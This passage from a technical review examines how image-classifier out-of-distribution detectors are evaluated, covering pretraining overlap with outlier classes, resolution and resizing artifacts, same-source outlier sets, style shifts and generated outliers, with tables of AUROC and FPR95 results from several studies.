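Familiar outliers were easier to detect for the networks trained with labels, but harder for four of the five trained without them. Against ImageNet-30 alone, the ViT-S trained with labels scored 89.54%, while DINO scored 56.62%, not much better than guessing, even though DINO was slightly more accurate on CIFAR-100. Both were trained on the same images, so overlap cannot explain the 33-point gap. Overlap alone therefore does not ensure higher detection scores, at least for this score and for training without labels.

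Miyai and colleagues also tried five other scores that rely on the classifier's final layer. With MoCo v2, the weakest network, four of them did worse than MSP's 49.23% against ImageNet-30. GradNorm, which is based on gradients, scored 17.24%, so it ranked about 83 in every 100 pairs the wrong way round. Only DICE, which drops the less important connections to the final layer, did better, at 63.65%. Replacing the linear probe with a three-layer network barely changed the MSP result, which was 49.10%.

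### How labels could make the difference

Miyai and colleagues attribute the gap to linear separability, meaning how easily a flat boundary in feature space can divide the outliers from other images. In their account, labelled pretraining creates tight groups that stay outside the regions the linear probe assigns to known classes. Self-supervised pretraining does not encourage such groups. It may scatter airliners so widely that some fall deep inside a known class's region, where the classifier is confident.

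The toy classifier of turtles and sunflowers can show the effect. Its final layer uses only the first coordinate $z_1$, so MSP is $1/(1+e^{-|z_1|})$. Suppose airliners have a large second coordinate after either kind of pretraining, but their first coordinate stays near zero only after labelled pretraining. The training images are the same as before.

| Image | Feature vector | MSP (low = outlier) | kNN, k = 2 (high = outlier) |
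|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | (3, 0) | 0.953 | 1.41 |
| Sunflower | (−5, 0) | 0.993 | 1.41 |
| Airliner, labelled pretraining | (0.5, 6) | 0.622 | 6.18 |
| Airliner, labelled pretraining | (−0.5, 6) | 0.622 | 6.18 |
| Airliner, self-supervised | (4, 6) | 0.982 | 6.32 |
| Airliner, self-supervised | (−6, 6) | 0.998 | 6.00 |

After labelled pretraining, MSP correctly ranks all four pairs of an airliner and a known image, for an AUROC of 100%. After self-supervised pretraining, it correctly ranks only one, for an AUROC of 25%. The kNN score ranks every pair correctly in both cases because it also uses the second coordinate.

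The real networks behaved the same way. With kNN on the pretrained features, all seven scored between 99.95% and 100% on CIFAR-100 against ImageNet-30, and DINO rose from 56.62% to 100% with no change to its weights. The features already separated the outliers, but the linear probe did not use that difference.

The perfect scores are probably partly due to resolution, since the ImageNet outliers are sharp and the CIFAR images are enlarged from 32 pixels. On Caltech-101, which consists of ordinary-sized photographs, kNN scored between 96.2% and 98.6%. MoCo v2 still improved greatly, from 85.4% to 96.4%, but the ViT-S trained with labels did not improve.

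The explanation by linear separability is plausible but incomplete. Miyai and colleagues illustrate it with a drawing of the two kinds of boundary but do not measure separability in the networks. A compact group of airliners could also fall entirely inside the turtle region, and the classifier would then accept all of them. Something else must explain why labelled pretraining so consistently places its classes outside the known regions.

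The kNN score did worse than MSP with CIFAR-10 as the known set and CIFAR-100 as the outliers. It scored 81.6% on the labelled ResNet-50, compared with 88.3% for MSP, and 77.0% on MoCo v2, compared with 84.8%. Miyai and colleagues suggest that pretrained features may lack the information needed for images unlike the pretraining data. This would support the second view, but CIFAR-100 images also resemble CIFAR-10 images in style and subject, which makes them hard for any network to detect. The ViM score, which combines features with logits, did well on both kinds of outlier, scoring about 90% on CIFAR-100 and 100% on ImageNet-30 for all four ResNets.

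### Sharp photographs of unfamiliar classes

The main experiment compares sharp, familiar outliers with blurry, unfamiliar ones, and its result partly reverses when the known images are also sharp. With Food-101 as the known set, even the labelled ResNet-50 detected the familiar ImageNet-30 images less well (93.57%) than the unfamiliar iSUN ones (97.93%), and Caltech-101 gave the same order.

A smaller experiment in the same paper removes much of this difference by using unfamiliar outliers that are also sharp photographs. One set comes from SUN, a collection of scenes, and the other is a set of iNaturalist plants that *MOS* (2021) introduced for testing ImageNet-1k classifiers. The plant set has 10,000 images sampled from 110 classes picked by hand because ImageNet-1k lacks them, according to *Predicted Embedding Power Regression for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023). The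 table gives MSP results for the ResNet-50s with CIFAR-10 as the known set.

| Pretraining | ImageNet-30 (familiar classes) | iNaturalist plants | SUN scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 95.77% | 87.31% | 89.85% |
| BYOL | 86.02% | 83.63% | 88.40% |
| SwAV | 81.05% | 87.45% | 88.69% |
| MoCo v2 | 69.39% | 73.79% | 78.69% |

The labelled network scored six to eight points higher on classes it had learned in pretraining, as the second view predicts. SwAV and MoCo v2 scored four to nine points lower on those classes, and BYOL's result was mixed. The comparison is imperfect because plants and scenes differ from the objects in ImageNet-30, and a street scene may contain a car or a truck, which are CIFAR-10 classes. Class overlap still seems to help a network that learned the class names, and to hurt or do little for one that did not.

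These results come from linear probes, whereas Fort and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network. Miyai and colleagues repeated part of their test with full fine-tuning, again with CIFAR-10 as the known set, ImageNet-30 as the outliers and MSP as the score.

| Network | Linear probe | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, labels | 95.77% | 97.09% |
| ResNet-50, MoCo v2 | 69.39% | 93.04% |
| ViT-S, labels | 98.16% | 99.43% |
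| ViT-S, DINO | 80.00% | 99.13% |

Fine-tuning almost closed the gap between the two transformers. Miyai and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which further training overwrites what a network learned earlier, including what it learned about the outliers. Such forgetting would count against the second view, because a network that relied on recognising the outliers should do worse after forgetting them, and all four networks did better. But the researchers did not measure forgetting. Fine-tuning may instead have drawn the known classes into tight clusters, as it did in Fort and colleagues' projections.

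### CLIP and the size of the overlap

CLIP is harder to reconcile with the view that overlap inflates scores, because its training data contained far more images than ImageNet-1k. Miyai and colleagues fitted linear probes to the frozen features of CLIP and OpenCLIP, an open version trained on about two billion image-text pairs. All the networks below are ViT-B/16 models, with CIFAR-100 as the known set and MSP as the score.

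| Network | CIFAR-100 accuracy | ImageNet-30 | iNaturalist plants | Places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k, labels | 80.32% | 93.42% | 84.78% | 81.75% |
| CLIP | 82.39% | 68.04% | 71.66% | 61.41% |
| OpenCLIP | 83.05% | 73.54% | 80.06% | 73.34% |

CLIP classified the known images more accurately than the labelled network but, despite its broad training, scored 25 points lower on ImageNet-30. Miyai and colleagues take its low scores as further evidence that scattered features cause the problem. The size of the overlap does not predict the result either. OpenCLIP was trained on about five times as many images as CLIP, and its training data must have included at least as many of these classes, yet it did better on all three sets. With kNN in place of MSP, CLIP's score on ImageNet-30 rose from 68.04% to 99.97%.

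CLIP's poor result here also depends on the linear probe, which discards CLIP's ability to compare images with words. CLIP got its highest scores when Fort and colleagues used this ability by supplying the outlier names.

### Outliers chosen to be absent from ImageNet-21k

Fort and colleagues used transformers pretrained on the classes of ImageNet-21k rather than ImageNet-1k. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, argued that this made the CIFAR results unreliable. They counted more than 1,000 ImageNet-21k classes that overlap with CIFAR-10 but did not list them. If the count is correct, roughly one in twenty pretraining classes contained images of things that the test later presented as outliers.

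They built a new outlier collection, called Species, to avoid this problem. They chose species that match no ImageNet-21k class, and the collection has over 700,000 images from iNaturalist covering more than a thousand species in ten groups. They also note that iNaturalist has no images for more than half of known species, so even pretraining on the entire website would not cover them. This supports the second view's third premise for biology, where future outliers may really be new.

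Hendrycks and colleagues then tested a ResNet-style network, a ViT-B/16 and an MLP-Mixer, all trained on a cleaned version of ImageNet-21k. The ViT averaged an AUROC of 53.7% with MSP and 61.9% with MaxLogit, and the other two scored within about a point of it. The researchers conclude that vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21k are far from solving the problem and are not much better than other networks.

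Hendrycks and colleagues' test is very different from the one they criticise, however. The known set was ImageNet-21k itself, so the detector had to separate an unfamiliar frog from thousands of known classes, many of them animals. In Fort and colleagues' test, it had to separate outliers from only 10 or 100 classes. A transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 might detect Species images very well, but Hendrycks and colleagues did not try this. All three of their networks were also pretrained on the same data, so comparing them can show whether the architecture matters but not whether pretraining does.

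The results for the ten groups help separate the effect of class overlap from the effect of similarity to the pretraining images. By design, none of the groups has a matching class in ImageNet-21k, yet the ViT's MaxLogit score ranged from 47.5% for mammals and 49.0% for amphibians to 81.0% for microorganisms and 81.8% for protozoa. Overlap therefore can't explain the 34-point spread. The likely cause is that ImageNet-21k has many mammals that an unknown mammal could resemble, but few things that look like a protozoan.

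### Species against plants

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested eight networks with a smaller known set, ImageNet-1k, on outliers that included Species and the iNaturalist plants. ImageNet-21k probably covers many of these plants, since its classes include cherry trees, redwoods, bamboo and sugar cane, but nobody seems to have checked. If familiarity drives the scores, networks that learned from ImageNet-21k should detect the plants much more easily than Species.

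The figures are FPR95 values, here the share of outliers accepted as known. For each network and outlier set, the researchers report the best of 21 detectors, so every figure is somewhat optimistic.

| Network | Pretraining | iNaturalist plants | Species |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1k labels only | 31.4% | 63.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-21k labels | 1.5% | 41.6% |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | Hidden-patch training, then ImageNet-21k labels | 0.8% | 36.4% |
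| EVA02-L | Hidden-patch training, then ImageNet-21k labels | 1.2% | 40.2% |
| DINOv3-7B, frozen | No labels, Instagram images | 1.4% | 49.0% |

EVA02-L, a large transformer, wrongly accepted about one in 80 plant images but two in five Species images. This gap seems to strongly support the second view, but two other differences between the sets could produce much of it.

The NINCO team had earlier drawn 400 images from each of several popular outlier sets and removed every image that showed an ImageNet-1k object. They kept 383 of the plant images but only 172 of the Species images. Hendrycks and colleagues had excluded species named in ImageNet-21k when they built Species, but a species that isn't named there can still belong to a broader ImageNet-1k class, such as dragonfly.

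On the cleaned images, EVA02-L's FPR95 was 15.1% for Species and 0.5% for plants. If the sample is typical, 43% of Species images are true outliers, and they contribute 0.43 × 15.1, or 6.5 points, of the original 40.2%, while the other 33.7 points come from images that a detector could reasonably accept. The gap between Species and plants is still large, at about 15 points, but it is based on 26 wrongly accepted Species images and two plants.

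Most Species groups are animals or other organisms that may resemble ImageNet-1k's many animal classes, while the plants have fewer close relatives there. The ResNet-50 was trained only on ImageNet-1k, whose classes exclude the plants and should exclude Species, yet it accepted 32 percentage points more of the Species images than of the plant images. For EVA02-L the gap was 39 points. By this measure, most of the gap was present without ImageNet-21k training.

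In relative terms, the evidence better supports the second view. The ViT-B/16 accepted 95% fewer plant images than the ResNet-50, but only 35% fewer Species images. Part of this difference comes from contamination, since some Species images show known classes, which even a well-trained detector should accept. The two networks also differ in architecture, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the pretraining data.

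Species images became easier to detect, even though ImageNet-21k had no class for them. The first view predicts this improvement, and familiarity with the outlier classes cannot explain it. DINOv3 shows a similar contrast between the two sets, but nobody has checked how many of the species appear in its pretraining images.

### Bacteria that pretraining did not include

Fort and colleagues' DNA experiment, which uses recently discovered bacteria as outliers, comes closest to keeping the test outliers out of pretraining entirely. Detecting unknown bacteria is also a practical problem, since around 60% to 80% of sequences in real samples may come from them.

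Each example was a DNA sequence of 250 letters (A, C, G or T). Fort and colleagues hid 15% of the letters and trained a transformer to predict them. It predicted 48% of them correctly, about twice the rate expected from guessing. They then fine-tuned the whole transformer on the known groups. The earlier convolutional network in the table had no pretraining.

| Network | Accuracy on known groups | Mahalanobis AUROC | Mahalanobis FPR95 | MSP AUROC |
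|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 85.93% | 64.75% | 77.76% | 65.84% |
| Pretrained transformer | 89.84% | 77.49% | 68.22% | 73.53% |

Even after the gain in AUROC, the detector was poor. To catch 95% of the unknown bacteria, it would wrongly flag 68% of the known ones.

The transformer's scores also followed genetic distance more closely than the convolutional network's. For each unknown group, the researchers measured how far its DNA was from the nearest known group. The convolutional network's Mahalanobis results had no relation to this distance ($r^2=0.0000$), while the pretrained transformer was better at detecting more distant groups. We would expect this pattern if the transformer's features reflect real differences between bacteria. Its pretraining data did not include the unknown groups.

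The separation between pretraining and test was less strict than it sounds, however. The researchers had added 60 further outlier groups, the bacteria from the years in between, to the pretraining data. They also used those groups to decide which saved version of each network to test. The test groups were new to the network, but its pretraining had included other bacteria outside the known classes.

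The 77% here is 19 points below the 96% on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, but the two tests differ in too many ways to attribute that gap to the missing overlap. A short stretch of DNA may carry too little information to identify its source, whereas a person can usually name the object in a CIFAR image. The DNA transformer was small, with six layers, and its pretraining data came from a narrow set of bacteria. It also learned without labels, while the image transformer learned from labels in 21,000 categories. Any of these differences could lower the score even if the overlap were complete.

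Fort and colleagues gave the finished DNA transformer labelled examples of the test groups. With 100 examples per group, the AUROC reached 88.49%, still below the score that the image transformer had reached without any such examples. This experiment did not directly measure the effect of overlap. To do that, they could have pretrained a second DNA transformer with unlabelled sequences from the test groups included. Comparing the two networks would have shown how much prior exposure helped in that domain.

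### What a removal study would need

None of the image experiments described so far removes the outlier classes from the pretraining data and retrains the network. *OpenPatch* provides only weak evidence because it uses three-dimensional data. A study with photographs would need to do more than remove those classes.

Removing classes also makes the pretraining collection smaller and less varied, which could lower the scores for reasons unrelated to familiarity. A crossed design would avoid this. The researcher picks two groups of classes, $X$ and $Y$, with similar numbers of images and no overlap with the known set. One network is pretrained without $X$ and another without $Y$, and both are tested on outliers from each group. If $A_{-X}(Y)$ is the AUROC on $Y$ of the network pretrained without $X$, the effect of overlap is

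$$E=\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\big(A_{-Y}(X)-A_{-X}(X)\big)+\big(A_{-X}(Y)-A_{-Y}(Y)\big)\Big]$$

Each bracket compares two networks on the same test images, one whose pretraining data included a given group and one whose data did not. The AUROCs below are hypothetical.

| Network | Outliers from $X$ | Outliers from $Y$ |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained without $X$ | 90% | 97% |
| Pretrained without $Y$ | 96% | 93% |

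The effect would be half of (6 + 4), or 5 points. The difference in difficulty between the two groups and the slight difference in overall quality between the two networks would cancel out.

The researcher would have to remove outlier objects from images under other labels too, because a photograph labeled "parking meter" may show a car. For self-supervised networks, these leftover cars could matter as much as the deleted ones. Finding them would require an object detector or human checkers, and the researcher should report how many outlier objects the search missed.

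Another difficulty with near-OOD tests is that removing every truck from ImageNet-21k, to eliminate the overlap with CIFAR-10's trucks, would also remove images the network would use to learn about CIFAR-100's pickup trucks. A lower detection score could then mean that the network had poorer features for the known classes. Outliers such as airplanes would give a cleaner result, because their only close relative in CIFAR-100 is the rocket.

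The study would have to repeat each pretraining run several times, with and without labels, and test each network with both a linear probe and full fine-tuning. Miyai and colleagues' results suggest that the effect could be positive for labelled pretraining and negative for self-supervised pretraining when the score is MSP, so averaging over both might hide it. With CIFAR-10 as the known set, their ImageNet-30 outliers cover only 26 of the 1,000 ImageNet-1k classes, so a team could limit the computation by leaving out those classes and retraining a ViT-S on 97% of the original images.

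## Do the detectors respond to what an image shows or to how it was made?

A near-perfect score can also come from how researchers build the test, whatever the network learned in pretraining. They usually take the known images from one collection and the outliers from another, so the two sets differ in resolution, compression, cropping and source as well as in what they show. If every outlier carries some mark of its source that no known image has, a detector that responds only to that mark will rank every pair correctly and score 100%.

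When a detector separates house numbers from CIFAR-100 images, we can't tell from the AUROC whether it responded to the digits or to their framing and texture. Researchers can test this by removing differences in source while keeping the classes different, or by changing the look of known images while keeping their class.

### Enlarged thumbnails against sharp photographs

Resolution is the clearest example of how the way an image was made could affect a detector. Enlarging a CIFAR image from 32 to 224 pixels a side spreads each original pixel over a block of about 7×7. A 16×16 patch of a vision transformer then covers only about five original pixels, while a patch of an ImageNet photograph can contain 256 different ones. A network sensitive to fine detail could tell the two datasets apart by this difference alone.

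Miyai and colleagues' kNN results partly fit this explanation. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC among their seven frozen networks when the outliers are sharp ImageNet photographs.

| Known set | Known images | Against ImageNet-30 | Against ImageNet-20-O |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Enlarged from 32 pixels | 99.99–100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | Enlarged from 32 pixels | 99.95–100% | 100% |
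| Caltech-101 (objects) | Ordinary photographs | – | 96.21–98.56% |
| Food-101 (dishes) | Ordinary photographs | 99.77–99.94% | – |

Every network detected ImageNet-20-O images perfectly when CIFAR was the known set, but not when Caltech-101 was. This may be because Caltech-101, unlike CIFAR, does not differ from ImageNet-20-O in resolution, though Miyai and colleagues did not test that. Alternatively, the classes in Caltech-101 may be closer to those in ImageNet-20-O, since both sets consist largely of photographs of objects.

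The Food-101 results suggest that resolution is not the only explanation. These photographs are not enlarged thumbnails either, yet all seven networks scored above 99.7% on them. Plates of food look very different from airliners and digital clocks, so a difference in content may be enough for a near-perfect score.

The opposite comparison uses close classes at equal resolution. With CIFAR-10 as the known set and CIFAR-100 as the outliers, both enlarged from 32 pixels, the Mahalanobis distance scored between 72.8% and 76.6% on the four ResNet-50s. With ImageNet-30 as the outliers instead, it scored 100% on all four. Both the resolution and the closeness of the classes changed between the tests, so the difference of about 25 points can't be attributed to either one alone.

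Shrinking the ImageNet outliers to 32×32 pixels, enlarging them again and repeating the kNN test would separate the effect of what the images show from the effect of how they were made. Barkley and colleagues resized their small collections this way, and the Mahalanobis distance on frozen DINOv3 features still separated house numbers from CIFAR-10 almost perfectly. Far-OOD detection can therefore stay near-perfect at equal resolution, but this doesn't show how much resolution contributed to the ImageNet results.

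### Noise from faulty resizing

Some outlier sets also contain damaged images. The resized versions of LSUN and ImageNet released with ODIN became standard outliers for CIFAR classifiers. Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020) found in *CSI* that these images contain artificial noise from a broken resizing operation.

To see how easily a detector could exploit such noise, they wrote an OOD score that uses no neural network. It first adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels, a quantity known as total variation, and then measures how far the result lies from the average of the $M$ training images $x_m$:

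$$\mathrm{TV}(x)=\sum_{(i,j)}\lVert x^{(i)}-x^{(j)}\rVert^2,\qquad s(x)=\left|\mathrm{TV}(x)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\mathrm{TV}(x_m)\right|$$

The sum is over all pairs of neighbouring pixels. In a toy example, the image is a strip of four grey pixels and the training average is 700.

| Image | Pixel values | Total variation | Score (high = outlier) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph | 20, 30, 45, 25 | 725 | 25 |
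| House number | 20, 22, 21, 23 | 9 | 691 |
| Badly resized photograph | 20, 60, 15, 50 | 4,850 | 4,150 |

A smoothness score flags images that are much smoother or much rougher than the training images, whatever they show. With CIFAR-10 as the known set, it reached an AUROC of 85.88% against real house numbers, compared with 88.6% for the MSP of an ordinary ResNet-18 classifier in the same study. Tack and colleagues report that the smoothness score also detected the faulty LSUN and ImageNet sets well, but not the corrected versions they made with a sound resizing operation.

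The corrected versions were harder for trained networks too. The table gives the AUROC of four detectors with CIFAR-10 as the known set. "Rotation prediction" is a network trained without class labels to recognise how far an image has been rotated. CSI is the contrastive method of Tack and colleagues, which also trains the network to distinguish a photograph from rotated copies of it.

| Detector | LSUN, faulty | LSUN, corrected | ImageNet, faulty | ImageNet, corrected |
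|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation prediction, no labels | 89.2% | 77.7% | 90.5% | 83.2% |
| CSI, no labels | 97.5% | 90.3% | 97.6% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary classifier, MSP | 90.7% | 87.5% | 88.3% | 87.4% |
| CSI with labels, MSP | 96.3% | 92.1% | 96.2% | 92.4% |

For CSI without labels, the share of wrongly ordered pairs rose from 2.5% on the original LSUN set to 9.7% on the corrected one. The ordinary classifier lost only three points on LSUN and one on ImageNet, so detectors seem to have relied on the noise to different degrees. Some of the drop in performance could come from the content of the pictures, because Tack and colleagues also sampled new ones for the corrected sets.

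The finding affects how to read earlier results. Sastry and Oore's Gram-matrix detector, which relies heavily on texture, scored above 99% on resized LSUN photographs. Those photographs probably came from the faulty release, so the noise may have helped. The fine-tuned transformer of Koner and colleagues scored only 94.6% on resized LSUN images. That lower score may not be a weakness, since a detector that ignores pixel noise would do worse on images that contain it.

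### Outliers from the same source

Correcting one fault still leaves two collections with different origins. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, therefore built an outlier set, also called ImageNet-OOD, from the same source as the known images. The known classes are those of ImageNet-1k. The outliers come from the rest of ImageNet-21k, whose creators collected both parts by the same procedure. Yang and colleagues then narrowed down the classes:

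1. They removed every ImageNet-1k class together with its broader and narrower categories. "Frozen dessert" had to go, for instance, because it includes the known class "ice cream".
2. They removed all living things, because ImageNet's category tree treats them inconsistently. It does not place cattle under "herbivore", although the herbivore images include cattle.
3. They removed classes that a network could reasonably treat as variants of a known one. A classifier that separates dogs from vehicles may in effect have learned "animal" against "vehicle", and then it is unclear whether a cat is an outlier.
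4. They compared the remaining classes with their nearest relatives among the known classes by eye, and dropped those that look alike, such as violas and violins.

The manual selection took 20 hours, and a final check for mislabelled images took six more. The set has 31,807 images in 637 classes. It minimises covariate shift, but some may remain. It has no animal or plant classes, although ImageNet-1k has many.

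Yang and colleagues ran nine OOD scores on 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1k and averaged the AUROCs over the networks. They compared ImageNet-OOD with OpenImage-O, a hand-checked outlier set from a different photo collection. ASH-B and ReAct alter the network's activations before computing a score.

| Score | Against OpenImage-O | Against ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6% | 79.8% |
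| MaxLogit | 87.9% | 80.5% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 79.9% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% |
| ASH-B | 90.1% | 79.5% |
| ReAct | 82.7% | 63.4% |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0% | 64.8% |
| kNN | 76.0% | 59.3% |

ASH-B beat the MSP baseline by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O, and ViM beat it by 4.3. Both advantages disappeared on ImageNet-OOD. The ninth score, based on the cosine between features and class weights, did best there with 80.7%, 0.9 points above MSP.

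Even MaxLogit's gain of 0.7 points came from misclassified known images, not from spotting outliers better. Yang and colleagues split the known images into those the classifier got right and those it got wrong. MaxLogit separated the correctly classified images from the outliers slightly less well than MSP did (86.3% against 86.9%), but it separated the misclassified ones better (61.8% against 54.7%) because it rated them as more familiar. MaxLogit would therefore be worse than MSP for a system that uses the detector to catch the classifier's mistakes.

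Yang and colleagues examined the images on which the scores disagreed most and found that ViM tended to flag images that look like textures, while ASH-B tended to flag images that look like text. Such a bias would help a detector on a dataset of surface patterns or house numbers even if it couldn't recognise unknown classes in other datasets.

The gains may also have disappeared because these outliers are closer in meaning to the known classes than the outliers in OpenImage-O are. Yang and colleagues chose outlier classes that are siblings of known ones, as an oven is a sibling of a microwave. Their experiment shows that the newer scores don't help on this harder set with little covariate shift, but it can't fully separate the effect of the smaller shift from the effect of the closer meaning.

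ImageNet-OOD also brings back the problem of pretraining overlap, because all its classes belong to ImageNet-21k and are therefore familiar to a transformer pretrained on that full collection. The 13 convolutional networks avoided this problem because they had seen only ImageNet-1k. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) uses the set to test CLIP, whose web training images probably cover most of the same objects. Because the outliers share a source with the known images, a high score can't be explained by differences in how the two sets were made, but it is more likely to reflect pretraining on the outlier classes.

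Rozumnyi and colleagues warn that ImageNet-OOD and NINCO both bring in images from outside ImageNet-1k, which could carry a covariate shift that a detector can exploit. They instead took their outliers from the ImageNet-1k validation set, using mislabelled pictures that show something outside the 1,000 classes, such as a fish called a Denison barb labelled "electric ray". Annotators confirmed 655 of these pictures, covering 522 classes.

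With source held constant in this way, every combination of network and detector had an FPR95 of at least 51%. Among the eight supervised networks, the lowest was 64.4%, for a linear probe on frozen DINOv3 features. The same network had accepted only 1.4% of the iNaturalist plants.

The lack of a difference in source explains at most part of that gap. Human checkers miss a labelling error only if the picture resembles a known class. They would be unlikely to miss a house number labelled as a fish, and more than half of the 655 images show a near relative of the class on their label. This method therefore yields only close outliers and can't supply a far-OOD test.

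### Known classes in a new style

In the reverse experiment, Yang and colleagues kept the classes the same and changed how the images looked. They used ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of 200 ImageNet-1k classes, and ImageNet-C, which contains ImageNet photographs with added noise, blur and similar damage. They set each detector's threshold to reject 75% of the ImageNet-OOD images, then counted how many correctly classified images of known classes it also rejected.

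| Score | Ordinary photographs | Renditions | Damaged photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 18.0% | 41.9% | 53.6% |
| MaxLogit | 17.8% | 58.7% | 65.6% |
| ViM | 22.2% | 68.8% | 85.3% |
| Mahalanobis | 59.0% | 80.2% | 91.7% |
| kNN | 57.8% | 83.1% | 92.3% |

ViM discarded about one in five ordinary photographs and more than two in three renditions, although the classifier had named the object correctly in all of them. The effect was even stronger for sketches. When Yang and colleagues used sketches of known classes as the known images, kNN scored 26.3% against ImageNet-OOD, meaning that in roughly three pairs out of four it rated a sketch of a known object as more outlying than a photograph of an unknown one. MSP was least affected, but its score of 46.4% was still slightly worse than guessing.

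To check whether renditions are further from the training images than the ImageNet-OOD images are, Yang and colleagues measured each picture's distance to its nearest ImageNet-1k image, using a separate network trained without labels on a different photo collection. They divided each set into 100 groups by this distance, computed an AUROC for every group and fitted a line to each set. At the same distance, the energy, ViM and ReAct scores detected renditions more easily than unknown classes. For energy, the line for renditions started about nine points higher. For MSP, the difference was not statistically significant. The distances may understate how unusual a painting looks, because the separate network's contrastive training teaches it to disregard changes of colour and framing.

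They also ran the detectors on five ResNet-50s with random weights. These networks have not learned the known classes, so the detectors should not score any picture as more familiar than another, and AUROC should stay near 50%. It did for ImageNet-OOD, which suggests that the set has no obvious low-level difference from ImageNet-1k and partly answers Rozumnyi and colleagues' concern. But the detectors scored blurred photographs as less familiar than ordinary ones, and noisy photographs and renditions as more familiar, so image statistics alone can push a score in either direction.

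Whether a detector is wrong to reject a known class in a new style depends on its purpose. A flagged sketch of a turtle is no use to someone looking for new classes, but someone who wants to prevent wrong answers may welcome the flag if the classifier gets the sketch wrong. Yang and colleagues also tested this second goal, and MSP did better than all eight alternatives in every comparison.

These figures come from convolutional networks without broad pretraining. The Mahalanobis and kNN scores were weak on those networks even with ordinary photographs, but they often work well on pretrained transformers. Their high rejection rates may therefore not hold for pretrained transformers.

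In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) study changes of style that affect the outliers too, as when bad weather makes both familiar and unfamiliar objects look different from the training photographs. They applied 15 kinds of damage, at the highest severity, to both the known images and the outliers. Scores that rely on statistics of the clean training set, such as the Mahalanobis distance, kNN and ViM, fell to an AUROC of around 50% on the ImageNet tests.

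The networks still distinguished the two groups, however. Lee and colleagues separately averaged the feature vectors of the known images and the outliers, then drew a line between the two averages. Positions along that line separated the groups well under every kind of damage, although the line's direction changed with the damage. A detector that compares each picture with clean training images therefore uses a reference point that no longer applies for damaged images.

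Finding the line this way requires knowing which images are outliers. Lee and colleagues' method, DART, instead estimates the two averages from unlabelled test images as they arrive, starting from MSP. When separating damaged ImageNet photographs from damaged textures, it scored 15 AUROC points higher than established methods. Their main tests used batches with equal numbers of known images and outliers, which makes the outlier average much easier to estimate than if one image in 1,000 were an outlier.

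Because the AUROC compares damaged images with other damaged images, it doesn't measure what share of damaged known images a detector would flag at a threshold set on clean images. So the direct evidence that detectors flag known classes in a new style still comes from the 2023 experiment on convolutional networks. The results of Lee and colleagues are consistent with it, since damage that moves all images away from the training features would make known images look foreign too.

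### Errors that follow the content

Detectors respond to what an image shows as well as to its style. Tack and colleagues trained a small network on one CIFAR-10 class at a time and used the other nine classes as outliers. All the images come from one collection and have the same size and processing, so a detector can't use either to identify the outliers.

| Known class | Hardest outliers | AUROC | Easiest outliers | AUROC |
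|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Dog | 67.0% | Ship | 92.8% |
| Deer | Horse | 69.0% | Truck | 98.8% |
| Truck | Car | 72.3% | Cat | 99.5% |
| Dog | Horse | 76.6% | Ship | 98.6% |

The hard pairs are mostly those that a person would also find similar. The average score over all ten known classes was 94.3%. Resemblance can't be the only factor, because cats scored 90.3% when dogs were the known class, while dogs scored 67.0% when cats were. The network may have learned a broader representation of cats than of dogs, so that more outliers fall inside it.

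Fort and colleagues' pretrained transformers made similar mistakes, grouping trucks with buses and worm-shaped digits with worms. The vehicle errors come from a test whose known images and outliers have the same size and much the same style, so the transformers could hardly have detected the outliers from a difference in resolution or a resizing fault. The pretrained transformers also made their largest gain over earlier methods on that test.

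## Does success on distant outliers carry over to close ones?

If near-perfect scores on distant outliers came from a general ability to notice unfamiliar images, a detector should lose accuracy slowly as the outliers come to resemble the known classes. The tests described so far can't show whether this happens, because the network, the known classes and the outliers usually all change from one test to the next. A better test would change only the outliers. It would need close outliers that are correctly labelled and have no artifacts from being collected from a different source, and such images are hard to find.

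### Outliers made by a generator

Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argued that vision transformers already scored close to the maximum on the CIFAR benchmarks and that researchers had chosen those benchmarks more or less arbitrarily. They generated their own outliers with a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and a second tries to tell them from real ones. They trained it to produce images that look like the known ones but belong to none of the known classes.

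Two extra terms in the training objective push the generator in that direction. One rewards images that a convolutional network represents much like a known image. The other rewards images on which an ensemble of $T$ classifiers disagrees:

$$I(x)=H\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} p_t(y\mid x)\right]-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} H\left[p_t(y\mid x)\right]$$

Here $p_t$ is the list of class probabilities from classifier $t$, and $H$ is the entropy, which is zero when the classifier is certain and grows as the probability spreads over more classes. If one classifier is certain of a turtle and another is certain of a sunflower, the average of their probabilities has an entropy of 0.69 and each classifier alone has an entropy of zero, so $I$ is 0.69. If both are undecided between the two classes, $I$ is zero. For ImageNet, Mukhoti and colleagues kept only images with $I$ between 0.4 and 0.8, to exclude images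 of known classes and images that were too strange.

With ImageNet as the known set, the best of four vision transformers scored an AUROC of 91.4% on ImageNet-O, an older set of difficult photographs, and 84.7% on the generated images. The other three scored eight or nine points lower on the generated images than on ImageNet-O. A ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100 scored 79.0% against CIFAR-10 and 56.4% against generated images, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

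However, the generated images may be poor substitutes for real outliers. Mukhoti and colleagues observe that the images contain patches of the original classes in an odd order, which makes them unrecognisable. The disagreement term also favours images on which individual classifiers are confident but contradict one another, so the test may be especially hard for confidence-based scores.

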